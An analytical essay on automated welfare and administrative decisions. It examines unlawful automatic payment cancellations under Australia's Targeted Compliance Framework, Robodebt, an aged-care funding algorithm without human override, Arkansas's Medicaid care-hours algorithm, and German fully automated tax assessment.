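The Targeted Compliance Framework began on 1 July 2018. It penalises unemployed people who repeatedly fail to meet their "mutual obligations", such as applying for a minimum number of jobs and attending appointments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy. Services Australia, which runs the Centrelink benefits service, decides the penalties. Outside organisations called providers set most people's obligations and record when someone misses one.

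A person can move through three zones:

- **Green Zone:** Everyone starts here. Anyone who misses an obligation without a valid reason gets a demerit and enters the Warning Zone.
- **Warning Zone:** After three demerits, the provider interviews the person to check whether the obligations are suitable. After five, Services Australia makes its own assessment. People it considers capable of meeting their obligations enter the Penalty Zone, and the others return to the Green Zone.
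- **Penalty Zone:** The first failure costs one week's payment and the second costs two. After the third, the person loses the payment altogether, has to wait four weeks and must then apply again.

In the Penalty Zone, a Services Australia officer considers whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the officer accepts the excuse for a third failure, the payment continues. If not, the officer records the failure, and the computer immediately cancels the payment.

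When the Ombudsman reported, the usual rates of JobSeeker Payment ran from A$715.10 to A$836.50 a fortnight, while the poverty line for a single adult was A$978 by one estimate. A cancellation cost a recipient at least A$1,430, or two fortnightly payments at the lowest of these rates.

### From "must" to "may"

Section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 sets out the penalty. Before the amendment, the official had to impose it on anyone who had persistently failed to meet their obligations and had no reasonable excuse. That rule is easy to program, and automatic cancellation matched it.

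The amendment took effect on 8 April 2022. It kept both conditions but also required an official who had rejected someone's excuse to consider whether cancellation was the right response in that person's circumstances. For example, someone might miss a morning appointment and turn up later that day. An official could find the excuse poor and still think four weeks without payments too harsh.

Officials could not make that choice in the software, because recording the failure triggered the cancellation. The Ombudsman found that they did not consider the question separately either.

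Lawyers call this a failure to exercise a discretion. An official who does not know they have a choice has not made the decision the law requires, however carefully they considered the excuse. The cancellation is unlawful even if a properly informed official would probably have reached the same result. A court would normally send such a case back to the official, as with the heating applicant who had heavy medical bills.

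In Australia, every automatic cancellation under section 42AF(2) after 8 April 2022 fell outside the programmed scope, even in cases where any official would have imposed the penalty. The Universal Credit calculation, by contrast, went wrong only for people with certain pay dates.

Section 6A of the Act lets DEWR's secretary, the official who heads the department, use computer programs to make decisions, so automation was not in itself the problem. But this program had no rules for exercising a discretion. It could have left the choice to a person, as the British Nationality Act program did, by prompting an officer to decide whether to cancel the payment and waiting for the answer. Officers would also have needed guidance, since the Act does not list what they should weigh.

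### Why two agencies missed the change

DEWR had asked for the new wording. It told the Ombudsman that the amendment was meant "to better reflect existing practice and procedures", so it had planned no changes to either. The explanatory memorandum, the official document that explains a bill to Parliament, partly supports this account. But it also describes a power not to cancel when the penalty would have no practical effect or is "otherwise not the appropriate response". Parliament enacted that broad power, regardless of what DEWR intended.

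The department's policy staff knew that cancellation was automatic and thought the lawyers knew too. The lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. They did not consider its effect on the software, and DEWR later said that the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions".

Services Australia came closest to spotting the problem. On 23 April 2021, after seeing a draft of the bill, it asked about the removal of "must" and said a meeting was "critically important". The agencies met four days later. DEWR then wrote that the bill would support rather than change existing processes, and that it understood the bill would not affect Services Australia. The Ombudsman found no record of how Services Australia had answered its own question. The government introduced the bill a month after the meeting.

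Later checks were unlikely to find the mistake. DEWR tested its software against "business rules", the department's own description of what the software should do, and could not show that it also tested it against the Act. If the business rules are out of date, a program can pass such a test and still produce unlawful decisions. Services Australia checked whether decisions had support in legislation, but its staff assumed that automatic cancellations did. Catala's error messages would not have helped, because "no excuse, so cancel" contains neither a gap nor a conflict, and finding the mistake required someone to compare the program with the current Act.

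Parliament had provided one safeguard in the amending Act, which required DEWR's secretary to establish a Digital Protections Framework covering natural justice, human rights, transparency, privacy, accessibility and freedom from bias. DEWR drafted the framework and consulted on it in 2022 and 2023. A Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, then reported on robodebt, an automated scheme that had raised wrong welfare debts. The report led the secretary to put the framework on hold so that it would be consistent with the government's wider plans for regulating automated decisions.

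The Ombudsman thought DEWR should have introduced the framework and revised it later if necessary. He also thought its safeguards could have reduced the risk of the error. Whether they would have done so is uncertain, because DEWR described the draft framework as largely putting existing protections into law, and the problem had gone undetected under those protections.

### Who noticed, and how long it took

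The main events after the amendment were:

- **September 2023:** External lawyers advising DEWR on a different matter point out that the cancellations may be unlawful.
- **March 2024:** DEWR receives draft legal advice, having taken almost six weeks to request advice formally.
- **4 July 2024:** The secretary pauses cancellations under section 42AF(2) without a public announcement.
- **September 2024:** The lawyers finalise their advice. On 24 September DEWR also pauses cancellations under section 42AM, a separate rule for people who do not get back in touch with employment services.
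- **27 and 28 November 2024:** DEWR briefs the Ombudsman's office. The next day it mentions the July pause in a release of quarterly data.
- **26 February 2025:** The secretary tells a Senate committee that the problem may have affected 964 people.
- **5 June 2025:** DEWR begins contacting them about compensation.

The error went unnoticed for about 17 months, until lawyers working on something else found it. A person whose payment stopped after a third failure had little reason to suspect that the law now required another decision. Welfare groups had warned about automation in the framework since it began, but their warnings were general and did not identify the faulty rule.

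DEWR then took almost ten months to stop the cancellations. The Ombudsman did not decide whether DEWR should have stopped them in September 2023, when it knew only that there was a risk, but he thought that by March 2024 it knew enough to act without delay. He also thought the department had passed the risk to job seekers. This criticism seems fair, because DEWR could have resumed the penalties if the final advice had been favourable, whereas someone who loses four weeks' income may already have missed the rent by the time compensation arrives.

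The July pause was also incomplete. The word "may" applied equally to the smaller penalties of one or two weeks' payment, but DEWR did not pause those until 6 March 2025. In February 2025, seven months after cancellations had stopped, Services Australia was still telling people in writing that another failure could end their payment.

### Counting the people affected

The best-documented group is the 964 people whose payments the system cancelled under section 42AF(2) between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024. Some lost their payments more than once, so there were 985 cancellations. The figure 964 in the Ombudsman's overview becomes "9642" when copied without formatting, because footnote number 2 directly follows it, but the rest of the investigation confirms 964.

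Another 45 people had their payments cancelled automatically under section 42AM after the secretary had decided to pause cancellations. Information Age, a technology publication, gives a total of 1,009, which combines these 45 people with the 964 affected by a different error, who did not get the discretionary decision the law required.

The figure of 1,009 does not include everyone affected by faults in the framework. Under section 42AM, people who missed an obligation could lose their payment if they did not reconnect with employment services within four weeks. The computer counted from the day it notified them of the failure instead of the day it notified them that they had to reconnect, which gave them two days too few. This was a programming mistake that had nothing to do with discretion, and DEWR dates the problem with these cancellations to December 2020, before the amendment.

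Estimates for section 42AM are much larger and less certain. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's second investigation, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025), cites an analysis in *The Guardian* estimating that more than 300,000 people had their payments illegally cancelled. DEWR also has doubts about penalties for people who lost a job through their own behaviour, and counts 8,659 such decisions affecting 8,546 people since April 2022.

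Of the 964 people, 46% were First Nations, compared with an average of 16% of those using the main employment service over roughly the same period. About a quarter had at least one recorded vulnerability, such as homelessness, mental illness or difficulty reading. Officials might well have considered these circumstances if they had known they had a choice.

### Robodebt: a method that was wrong from the start

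Automatic cancellation under section 42AF(2) matched the law for almost four years before the law changed, whereas Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used a calculation that never matched the law.

Australian unemployment benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Robodebt took tax office earnings records, which often covered a whole year, and spread the total evenly across the fortnights. It then compared the average with what the person had reported to Centrelink.

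Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and receives benefits for the next 13. She correctly reports no earnings while on benefits. Her income for the year is A$13,000, which averages A$500 a fortnight over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have left A$500 unreported in every fortnight on benefits. Under a simplified rule that cuts benefits by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, the calculation would show an overpayment of A$175 a fortnight and a total debt of A$2,275, even though she owes nothing.

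Averaging works for someone whose income is the same all year, but many people claim unemployment benefits because their income has changed. It can still be a reasonable method, and CPAG recommended it for Universal Credit claimants in Britain, where a rule change could have made it lawful. Robodebt used averages as evidence of debts under a law that required actual fortnightly earnings, and left people to disprove those debts, sometimes with years-old payslips.

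In November 2019 the government conceded a case brought by Deanna Amato, and the Federal Court declared that the information used against her could not establish a debt. In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission called robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In a passage quoted by the Ombudsman, the Commission also identified the removal of "the human element" as a key factor in the harm. The government agreed in 2020 to pay A$112 million in compensation to settle a class action, in addition to refunding and cancelling debts. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

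A proper legal check before launch should have stopped robodebt. Automatic cancellation under section 42AF(2) would have passed the same check in 2018, because the Act still used the word "must". To catch the later error, DEWR needed to repeat the check when the law changed.

### Compensation and the restart

The Ombudsman made seven recommendations in August 2025. He asked DEWR not to resume cancellations under section 42AF(2) until its processes and systems complied with the law, and to establish the overdue Digital Protections Framework. He asked both DEWR and Services Australia to clarify who checks the effect of new legislation on software, train staff every year in using discretion, and test continuously whether the framework complied with the law. He also wanted a plan for correcting errors, possibly for many people at once, and faster action when errors were discovered. DEWR accepted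 all seven recommendations, and Services Australia accepted the five addressed to it.

A separate review by the consulting firm Deloitte had already concluded that nobody could vouch for the computer system's decisions. It found that the system had become unstable and that its logic did not match the policy or the law. Deloitte later corrected some footnotes and references in its report, according to DEWR's *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program*.

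DEWR reviewed the 964 people's cases under a government scheme that compensates people for losses caused by defective administration. It decided to pay only those who would have kept their payments if an official had used the discretion lawfully. What an official would have decided is a reasonable question when compensating for a loss, although it does not affect whether a cancellation was unlawful. The question is hard to answer fairly because the Act lists no factors to weigh, nobody considered it at the time, and the department judging these cases was partly responsible for the error.

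The Ombudsman concluded in December 2025 that DEWR's approach was neither fair nor reasonable. People who disagreed with a refusal had to find information about events up to three years earlier, and DEWR's first letter did not give the date of the cancellation. People with further losses, such as the cost of borrowing money, had to make another claim. The Ombudsman thought DEWR should have invited people to describe all their losses, including stress, before deciding what to pay.

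By 1 December 2025, DEWR had recommended compensation in 651 cases, and 604 people had received a total of A$872,963.80. The average was about A$1,445, roughly four weeks of benefits, so most people probably got back little more than the payment they had lost. If each recommendation was for a different person, DEWR's own review implies that about two-thirds of the 964 should have kept their payments, and would have if the decisions had followed the word "may".

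Later that month the government announced funding for compensation and human decision-makers. In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), DEWR promised that officials would consider each person's circumstances, including domestic violence and the risk of homelessness, before reducing or cancelling a payment. In August 2026 DEWR's secretary, Simon Duggan, said in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that section 42AF(2) penalties would remain paused until these safeguards were in place, which he expected in the first quarter of 2027.

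DEWR resumed other parts of the framework sooner. On 26 October 2026 it restarted cancellations under section 42AM and suspensions for people who refuse suitable work. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, objected that DEWR had left important questions unanswered. The advocacy group says there were more than 80,000 cancellations under these rules in one year before the pause.

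In October 2025, DEWR argued that many people who lost payments under section 42AM might not have suffered, because a large majority of those who did not reconnect reported having a job three months later. That figure does not show when they found work, and some may have gone weeks without wages or benefits. In October 2026, DEWR began sending more than 50,000 invitations to claim compensation, according to Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026).

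The Digital Protections Framework was still a draft when cancellations resumed. DEWR's *Assuring the integrity of the Targeted Compliance Framework* reports that a public consultation took place in September 2026, more than four years after Parliament required the framework, and that the department was considering the responses.

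## Home-care funding decided by formulas that assessors could not override

Since November 2025, Australia's home-care assessors have had no power to change the funding level a computer assigns to an older person, even when they can see that it is too low. The officials who cancelled jobseeker payments, by contrast, had a choice under the law but did not know it. The assessors use the Integrated Assessment Tool, which the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes as using "a rules-based algorithm" to sort people into funding levels.

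### From an interview to a funding level

Support at Home is a federal programme that pays for care and household help so that older people can stay out of nursing homes. It began on 1 November 2025, together with a new Aged Care Act. An application goes through five steps:

1. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers in the tool. This can take three hours if the person's needs are complex. Assessors do about a quarter of the interviews by phone.
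2. Where the answers call for it, the assessor also uses one or more of 11 clinically validated tests.
3. An algorithm converts the answers into one of eight funding levels, a place in a more basic programme, or a refusal.
4. A second algorithm assigns a priority for Support at Home funding: urgent, high, medium or standard. As the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home* (2025) explains, the priority and the date of approval determine who gets money first.
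5. The assessor writes a support plan, and an assessment delegate, who holds the legal power to decide, approves the outcome.

The funding algorithm has three layers, according to internal papers in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). The first covers what the person can do. The second covers how well existing help meets the person's needs. The third adds "compounding factors", which make someone's situation more complex than that of others with the same abilities and help. This third layer consists of regression equations, which give each factor a numerical weight. The Aged Care Rules 2025 spell out the first two layers but do not include these equations.

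The eight levels are far apart. The annual amounts from 1 July 2026, in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2026), imply these differences, rounded to the nearest Australian dollar:

| Level | Annual funding | Difference from the level below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A$11,010 | – |
| 2 | A$16,451 | A$5,441 |
| 3 | A$22,537 | A$6,085 |
| 4 | A$30,469 | A$7,932 |
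| 5 | A$40,730 | A$10,261 |
| 6 | A$49,365 | A$8,636 |
| 7 | A$59,660 | A$10,295 |
| 8 | A$80,137 | A$20,477 |

A person placed one level too low therefore loses at least A$5,441 a year, and someone placed at level 7 instead of level 8 loses about a quarter of the level 8 budget.

### What assessors may change

The department published its updated manual, which set the limits on override, on 31 October 2025, one day before the programme started. Staff planned to phone the assessment organisations to explain it. Under the manual, assessors may depart from the tool's result to recommend residential care or a short-term programme, such as restorative or end-of-life care. They may not move someone from one ongoing level to another, for example from 3 to 4. The department ruled this out because it read section 81-10 of the Rules, which sets the criteria for each level, as allowing only the level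 the tool produces.

According to the papers' prepared answers to likely questions, assessors could not override the result for First Nations people but should consider the culturally appropriate tests in the tool. The prepared answer about hardship and other extenuating circumstances lists the three layers and says that people with similar needs will receive the same funding, which in effect means the calculation would not allow for such circumstances.

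The override function stayed in the software. An assessor who used it had to enter a reason, and the department planned to monitor its use and raise any departures from the manual with the assessor's employer. So the software could apparently accept a different level, but the law did not allow one. With the jobseeker payments, the law allowed a different decision but the software could not accept one.

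Assessors can describe a person's situation in free-text boxes, but the algorithm does not use these notes. Julia Atkinson, a department official, told a Senate hearing that using them was "not practical", according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. She said the notes help assessors write the support plan. Senator David Pocock asked what the delegates were for, since they could not change the result. Atkinson replied that they check whether the assessor has filled in the tool properly and whether the entries accurately represent the person.

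The government defends this arrangement as a way to make decisions more consistent. Assessors had wide discretion under the previous programme, Home Care Packages. Greg Pugh, a senior official in the department, told the senators that people with similar clinical needs had often received "vastly different outcomes" depending on where they lived and who assessed them. The department also points out that aged-care funding is limited, so giving more to one applicant can leave less for another. Pugh said the government had decided to remove the override, and the senators heard that it did so in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget.

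### A disease that moves faster than the assessment

Motor neurone disease gradually takes away a person's ability to move, speak and breathe. MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) puts average life expectancy at 27 months from diagnosis. The charity says the tool has no question about whether a person has this or any other degenerative disease, and that it assesses how the person is on a single day.

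The tool has no field for the diagnosis, a serious omission given the first two layers of the algorithm. A man who can still walk, and whose wife helps him dress, has moderate needs that his family largely meets. Six months later he may need breathing equipment and two people to lift him. A geriatrician who knew the diagnosis would plan for this, but the calculation leaves out that most important fact, as it did with the widow's injury compensation on the heating form.

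MND Australia describes a woman whom the tool placed at a significantly lower funding level than she had previously been approved for, although her health had worsened. After a reassessment, she learned that nobody could change the outcome. In *Senate Speech*, Scarr describes a person with motor neurone disease who asked for more support and got less. These accounts come from an advocate and an opposition politician, and neither includes the answers the assessor entered, so an outsider cannot tell whether the algorithm or a wrong entry caused the result.

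A person's priority for care can matter as much as the amount of funding. According to SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026), the Ombudsman's report includes a complaint from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and extensive needs but faced a wait of ten to eleven months. For someone with motor neurone disease, that wait would be more than a third of the average survival time after diagnosis. Assessors may recommend the end-of-life programme despite the tool's result, but it would not help until much later because it is for people with three months or less to live.

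MND Australia also objects that people with the disease can be found at every level of funding "despite having the same diagnosis". This is less persuasive than its complaint about the speed of decline, because somebody in the first months of the disease needs less help than somebody who can no longer swallow.

In June 2026, after a campaign by a well-organised charity, the government gave people with motor neurone disease priority access. This addresses the waiting time for only one disease, and people with rarer conditions that progress just as quickly still need someone to notice them.

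These outcomes may well be lawful, because the Rules themselves prescribe the criteria that the tool applies. Unlike the widow, a person with motor neurone disease has no overlooked provision to rely on and would probably have to challenge the Rules, as the four mothers challenged the Universal Credit regulations.

### Reviews, objections and trial data

An older person who disagrees with a funding level has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider it. By the time of the Senate hearing, the department had registered around 800 requests for internal review and finalised 181, changing the decision in 24 of them (13%). Aged Care Guide gives a larger set of results, in which the department affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, while 215 requests were withdrawn and 102 had no legal standing. Excluding the requests that were withdrawn or had no legal standing, the department changed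 59% of the 224 decisions.

The two percentages are hard to compare because the 181 may include withdrawn requests. Neither is an error rate for the tool, since many people who receive too little will not ask for a review, and those who do are more likely to have a strong case. A reviewer may also change a result because the assessor entered a wrong answer, which is not evidence of how the algorithm treats correct answers.

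Some of the strongest objections come from people who know the tool well. Lynda Henderson, who says she represented the Older Persons Advocacy Network on a working group that helped design it, said she felt "fury" at what it had become. She told HelloCare (*Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains*, 2026) that the group had intended assessors' notes and adjustments to count. She now receives home care and says her support has effectively shrunk. HelloCare also reports that the Australian and New Zealand Society for Geriatric Medicine called the tool "unsafe", and that some assessors resigned because they did not want to approve decisions they thought harmful.

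The department's main reply is that it built the algorithm on data from more than 22,000 assessments, collected in a three-month trial that began in April 2023. It hired the consulting firm Taylor Fry to review the data. Taylor Fry was more cautious than the department's use of its review suggests. It examined whether the data were fit for building a classification system, not whether the resulting system worked. It assumed that a person might still make the final funding decision, and excluded from its scope whether the system would perform well enough to do without one. It also thought it prudent to run such a system for a while before using it to determine anyone's funding.

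The depression scale and the two incontinence tests each had results from fewer than 3% of participants, or fewer than about 660 people. Taylor Fry thought that most participants had not met the criteria for taking them. That is probably right, but such small groups still give the designers less evidence for deciding how much a rare problem should count.

Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* finds no public evidence that anyone developed the tool in the ideal way, which is to assess many people, record the care they then receive, and check which amounts of care lead to good results. Experts instead used a person's answers to estimate how much support they would need. The article adds that each of the 11 tests has its own error rate and that these errors compound. They could, though errors in opposite directions would partly cancel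 out, and nobody has published an overall error rate for the tool.

### What the Ombudsman examined

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, announced an investigation in April 2026, after hundreds of complaints. His 104-page report, published on 26 October, made ten recommendations. It concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

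Much of the report concerns what the department knew and what it told the public. In a passage quoted by Orange City Life, Anderson wrote that the department had failed to understand key parts of the legal framework it had created, "nor did it understand what legal framework it was meant to create". Official information also gave the impression that trials and consultations had covered the current tool, when they had covered earlier versions under earlier legislation. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair* reports the finding that the department never meaningfully consulted anyone on the current model. This helps explain how the department can cite 22,000 trial assessments while its critics maintain that nobody tested the algorithm before launch.

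The Ombudsman also found weak supervision of the organisations that employ assessors. The department had not checked whether all assessors held the clinical qualifications their contracts required. Unqualified assessors may enter poor answers that no algorithm can correct, but they are also poorly suited to overriding its results.

The report found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Royal Commission into robodebt. One called for plain-language explanations, a route to review, and publication of the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The other called for a body to audit such decisions. Without more openness, Anderson considered the tool a "technological black box". A department official had written in October 2025 that it was "not a black box model", because independent experts could examine its equations. Both descriptions can be true,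 because the equations are simple enough to inspect, but until October 2026 the public had no adequate account of how the tool turned answers into results.

Anderson did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically right or establish how often they were wrong. Orange City Life reports that he described many outcomes as inappropriate, which is a fair account of the complaints but not a measured error rate. His finding that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent" is about the evidence for the system, and the algorithm could still perform well.

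His main recommendation was to change the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against an older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases.

### Corrections, a stalled bill and promised reviews

The government had started to make changes before the report appeared. In mid-June 2026 it announced that assessors could reopen a completed assessment to fix a genuine error. If the second version produced a different level, the assessor's manager would choose the more appropriate of the two. HelloCare says that people previously had to request a formal review, which could take 90 days, although the department's papers from 2025 mention a correction that delegates could request within 42 days. The new procedure only fixes errors in an assessment, so it does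 not help the man with motor neurone disease, whose answers were all accurate.

A bill from the opposition's aged-care spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, would go further by letting assessors vary a result they judged clinically inaccurate. It would also require notices to explain how the tool was used and let anyone assessed since November 2025 seek a reassessment. Egan (2026) reports in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that the Senate passed the bill although the governing Labor Party voted against it. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, promised that the government would introduce its own mechanism instead. Ruston's bill then stalled, and Aged Care Insite reports that Labor moved to shut down debate on it.

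The procedure that the government announced in July lets assessors refer a result to the department if they believe it is wrong. Anderson doubted that this was enough. On 16 October the government announced a stronger review for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to begin in January 2027. To be useful, the reviewer will need legal power to choose a level that the Rules do not produce, because running the same algorithm again would only add delay. The review's value will also depend on who may use it and how quickly it works.

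On 6 October the department published information about the funding algorithm. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce a person's result. Reproducing a result is a good practical test because a geriatrician who can enter a patient's answers and get the same level can also change one answer at a time to see what the algorithm ignores.

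The government has also commissioned an independent review of the funding and priority mechanisms, which it expects to table in Parliament in the first half of 2027. Ministers acknowledged in October that the assessment system "isn't always getting it right". In late November, a Senate committee's interim report went further and asked for an immediate change in the law to let assessors override the system at the point of assessment, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. An assessor's override would take effect with the first decision, while a review can begin only after it, a delay that matters to people who are seriously ill.

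### Arkansas and its home-care hours

The US state of Arkansas had made a similar change ten years earlier. Its Medicaid programme, which provides health cover for people on low incomes, pays for carers who help disabled people at home. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and used her judgement to set their weekly hours. The state then gave that decision to an algorithm. Nurses still asked the questions, but the software used the answers to place each person in one of 23 Resource Utilization Groups, which determined their hours.

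Colin Lecher described the effects in *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care*, a 2018 article in The Verge. The algorithm relied on about 60 descriptions, symptoms and ailments. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed and use the toilet, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. The state defended the change by arguing that the old system had invited favouritism and arbitrary decisions, a defence much like the one the Australian government would later use.

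Some of the errors were ordinary programming mistakes. Lecher reports that the software coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people, mostly by lowering their hours. The vendor had also used a version of the algorithm that failed to account for diabetes problems. The Arkansas designers had intended both conditions to count, whereas the Australian tool, according to MND Australia, has no question about diagnosis. The person at home cannot tell a coding error from a missing question by looking at the result, because both produce an ordinary-looking number of hours or dollars.

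People who had lost hours sued. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, they argued that the state had broken its own rule-making law by not giving the public proper notice that the new method would replace the nurses' discretion. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a preliminary injunction in their favour in November 2017, and a trial judge ruled against the method the following year. Neither ruling decided whether the algorithm allocated care well. Under these rulings, a state that gave proper notice and considered the public's comments could adopt the same 23 groups.

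*Ledgerwood* would be of limited use to an Australian applicant because Australia wrote its criteria into formal Rules, at least for the first two layers. That makes it harder to argue that officials introduced a method without making a proper rule. The argument looks stronger against the equations in the third layer, which are not in the Rules, although no Australian court appears to have considered it.

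### What override would cost in consistency

The best evidence for removing assessors' power to override the formula is a comparison Pugh gave the Senate. In 2024–25, assessors approved about 20–25% of Home Care Packages at level four, the highest level of the old programme, but in some jurisdictions the share was as high as 60%. It is hard to believe that differences in need alone explain so large a gap.

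Applicants' needs may have differed somewhat between regions, though. A region where people ask for help later, or where families live far away, will have more applicants with severe needs. Pugh's figures do not adjust for this, and they do not show whether two assessors would rate the same person differently. He also cited A$4 billion in unspent funds as a sign that some people had been given more than they needed. But money can go unspent because nobody is available to provide the care, and Rae has since blamed a shortage of provider capacity for underspending in the new programme.

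Assessors still use judgement when they cannot override the algorithm. For example, they have to decide whether a woman who can wash herself only on good days counts as able to wash herself. If two assessors answer differently, the same algorithm can give her different levels of funding. An assessor who knows that the result is final may also choose answers that lead to the result she thinks is right, and this use of discretion would go unrecorded. No published figures show how common this is.

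When assessors can override the algorithm, however, applicants with identical answers may receive different funding. Suppose an algorithm assigns the wrong level to 10 people in 100, and assessors override it 15 times. If they correct 8 of the 10 mistakes but change 7 results that were right, 9 people still end up at the wrong level. If they correct the same 8 but spoil only 2 right results, the number falls to 4, and most people would probably accept some inconsistency for that improvement. Whether overrides help enough to justify the inconsistency depends on how often assessors are right when they disagree with the algorithm, and neither side of the argument has published evidence on that.

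The department could measure the assessors' inconsistency and the algorithm's errors on the same cases. Two assessors would see the same sample of people independently, and a panel of clinicians who do not know the algorithm's result would then set a level for each person. A limited override would also produce useful data, since the software already prompts assessors for a reason. If assessors in one region raised levels far more often than those elsewhere, a supervisor could examine their files. If assessors everywhere kept raising the level for patients with the same disease, the designers would know which question was missing from the form.

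## Tax and administrative statutes that limit what a computer may decide

Since 1 January 2017, German law has allowed tax offices to assess income tax without any official involved. The same law lets taxpayers take their returns out of automated processing by writing in one field, whereas an Australian aged-care assessor cannot move an unusual client to a different funding level. Finland and the European Union also limit automated decisions by statute. In August 2026, by contrast, Australia authorised computers to make some disability insurance decisions that involve discretion.

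### How a German tax return reaches an official, or doesn't

Three provisions of the Federal Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal Code of Germany*, an official translation of the statute on tax procedure, work together:

- Section 155(4) lets a tax office assess a return entirely by computer, using the taxpayer's entries and the data it already holds, unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case.
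- Section 88(5) lets tax offices use a risk management system, which is software that picks out returns for a person to check.
- Section 150(7) requires the return to include a place where the taxpayer can enter anything that, in her opinion, calls for an official. If she uses it, section 155(4) treats this as a reason for an official to handle the case.

The risk filters are older than full automation. According to Schmidt, the tax administration set out to develop uniform software for the whole country under an agreement called KONSENS, which took effect in 2007, and the filters became part of that software. The 2017 rules set minimum standards for the filters. Officials must check whatever the filters flag, and must be able to select returns themselves. The system must also pick enough returns at random for a full check, and the authorities must regularly review whether the system works.

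*Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*, a scholarly chapter on the system, notes that the authorities keep the technical details secret. Disclosure could help taxpayers avoid the filters. For example, a taxpayer who knew that the filter ignored claims below 500 euros could claim 499. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking what the filters overlook.

German law allows a deduction for "extraordinary burdens", costs that a person cannot avoid and that most people in similar circumstances do not have. In an invented example, a single office worker without children has an income of €48,000 after work expenses and paid €9,000 to remove dry rot that threatened to bring down her roof. She has to bear about €2,727 of the cost herself (5% of the first €15,340 of her income and 6% of the rest), which leaves a deduction of about €6,273. A computer can calculate this, but it cannot tell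 from the figure of €9,000 whether the repair was unavoidable.

Suppose she enters the €9,000 among her extraordinary burdens and leaves the free-text field empty. If a filter flags the amount, an official checks it and may ask for the surveyor's report. If no filter flags it and the return is not in the random sample, the computer can accept the figure and issue the assessment. She gets the right result, but nobody has considered whether she was entitled to it, and a neighbour who entered €9,000 for a new bathroom might get the same deduction.

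Now suppose the previous owner of the house has offered to pay part of the bill, and the two of them are still arguing about how much. She can't enter that in a field for an amount, so she explains the dispute in the free-text field, and an official has to deal with at least that part of the return. Her own opinion that her case is unusual is enough, and she does not have to prove it. Under the instructions for the return, taxpayers should also use the field if they have deliberately taken a different view of the law from the tax administration's.

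Employers, pension funds and health insurers send figures directly to the tax office. Under section 150(7), these count as the taxpayer's own statements unless she enters something different in the place provided. If her employer reports the wrong salary and she leaves the field empty because she didn't notice, the computer uses the wrong salary to assess her tax.

In the last version of the story, she doesn't know that a repair can reduce her tax, so she doesn't mention it on her return, which looks ordinary. She has a month to object to the assessment, but she would find nothing in it to suggest why she should. Like the computer, an official reading the same return would not have known about the dry rot.

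### What auditors found

German tax offices track the share of returns that the computer completes alone, called the *Autofallquote*. A rising share shows that officials are doing less work, but it does not measure whether the assessments are right. An office could raise it just by loosening the filters. Audits of the filters are more informative, and several state audit offices have carried them out.

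The automatic risk check in Baden-Württemberg could handle data for at most seven rental properties, so officials had to process the rental income of anyone with eight or more without its help. Rechnungshof Baden-Württemberg (2020), the state's audit office, found clearly more errors in those cases and concluded that the system basically worked. Landlords with eight or more properties probably also have more complicated returns, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the finding suggests that passing a case outside the programmed scope to a person does not ensure a correct decision, since officials made more mistakes without the software than with it.

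Auditors in Rhineland-Palatinate reported that errors in handling returns selected by the software had cost €175,000 in tax (Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung*, 2020). Officials had no specific instructions on how widely or thoroughly to check a return, so two of them might treat the same warning differently.

These errors also weakened the system's main protection against undetected failures. The federal and state working groups that review the filters rely mostly on the randomly selected returns, because only those can show what the filters missed. If officials check the random returns carelessly, a filter that misses a whole type of case will appear to work. The auditors concluded that the working groups could not be sure that their data was reliable enough for decisions that affect the whole country.

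A year later, Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Einteilung von Einkommensteuerfällen in Risikoklassen als Bestandteil des Risikomanagements* (2021) found that missing rules for sorting taxpayers into risk classes endangered equal taxation. Officials also had to read the whole return to choose a class, which defeated the system's purpose of limiting them to spot checks. Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025), a follow-up to the office's 2022 report, reached similar conclusions and found that the system still had defects more than ten years after its introduction. Bavaria's auditors wanted better data and faster work on the software for reviewing the filters, and thought the state should reconsider the risk classes altogether.

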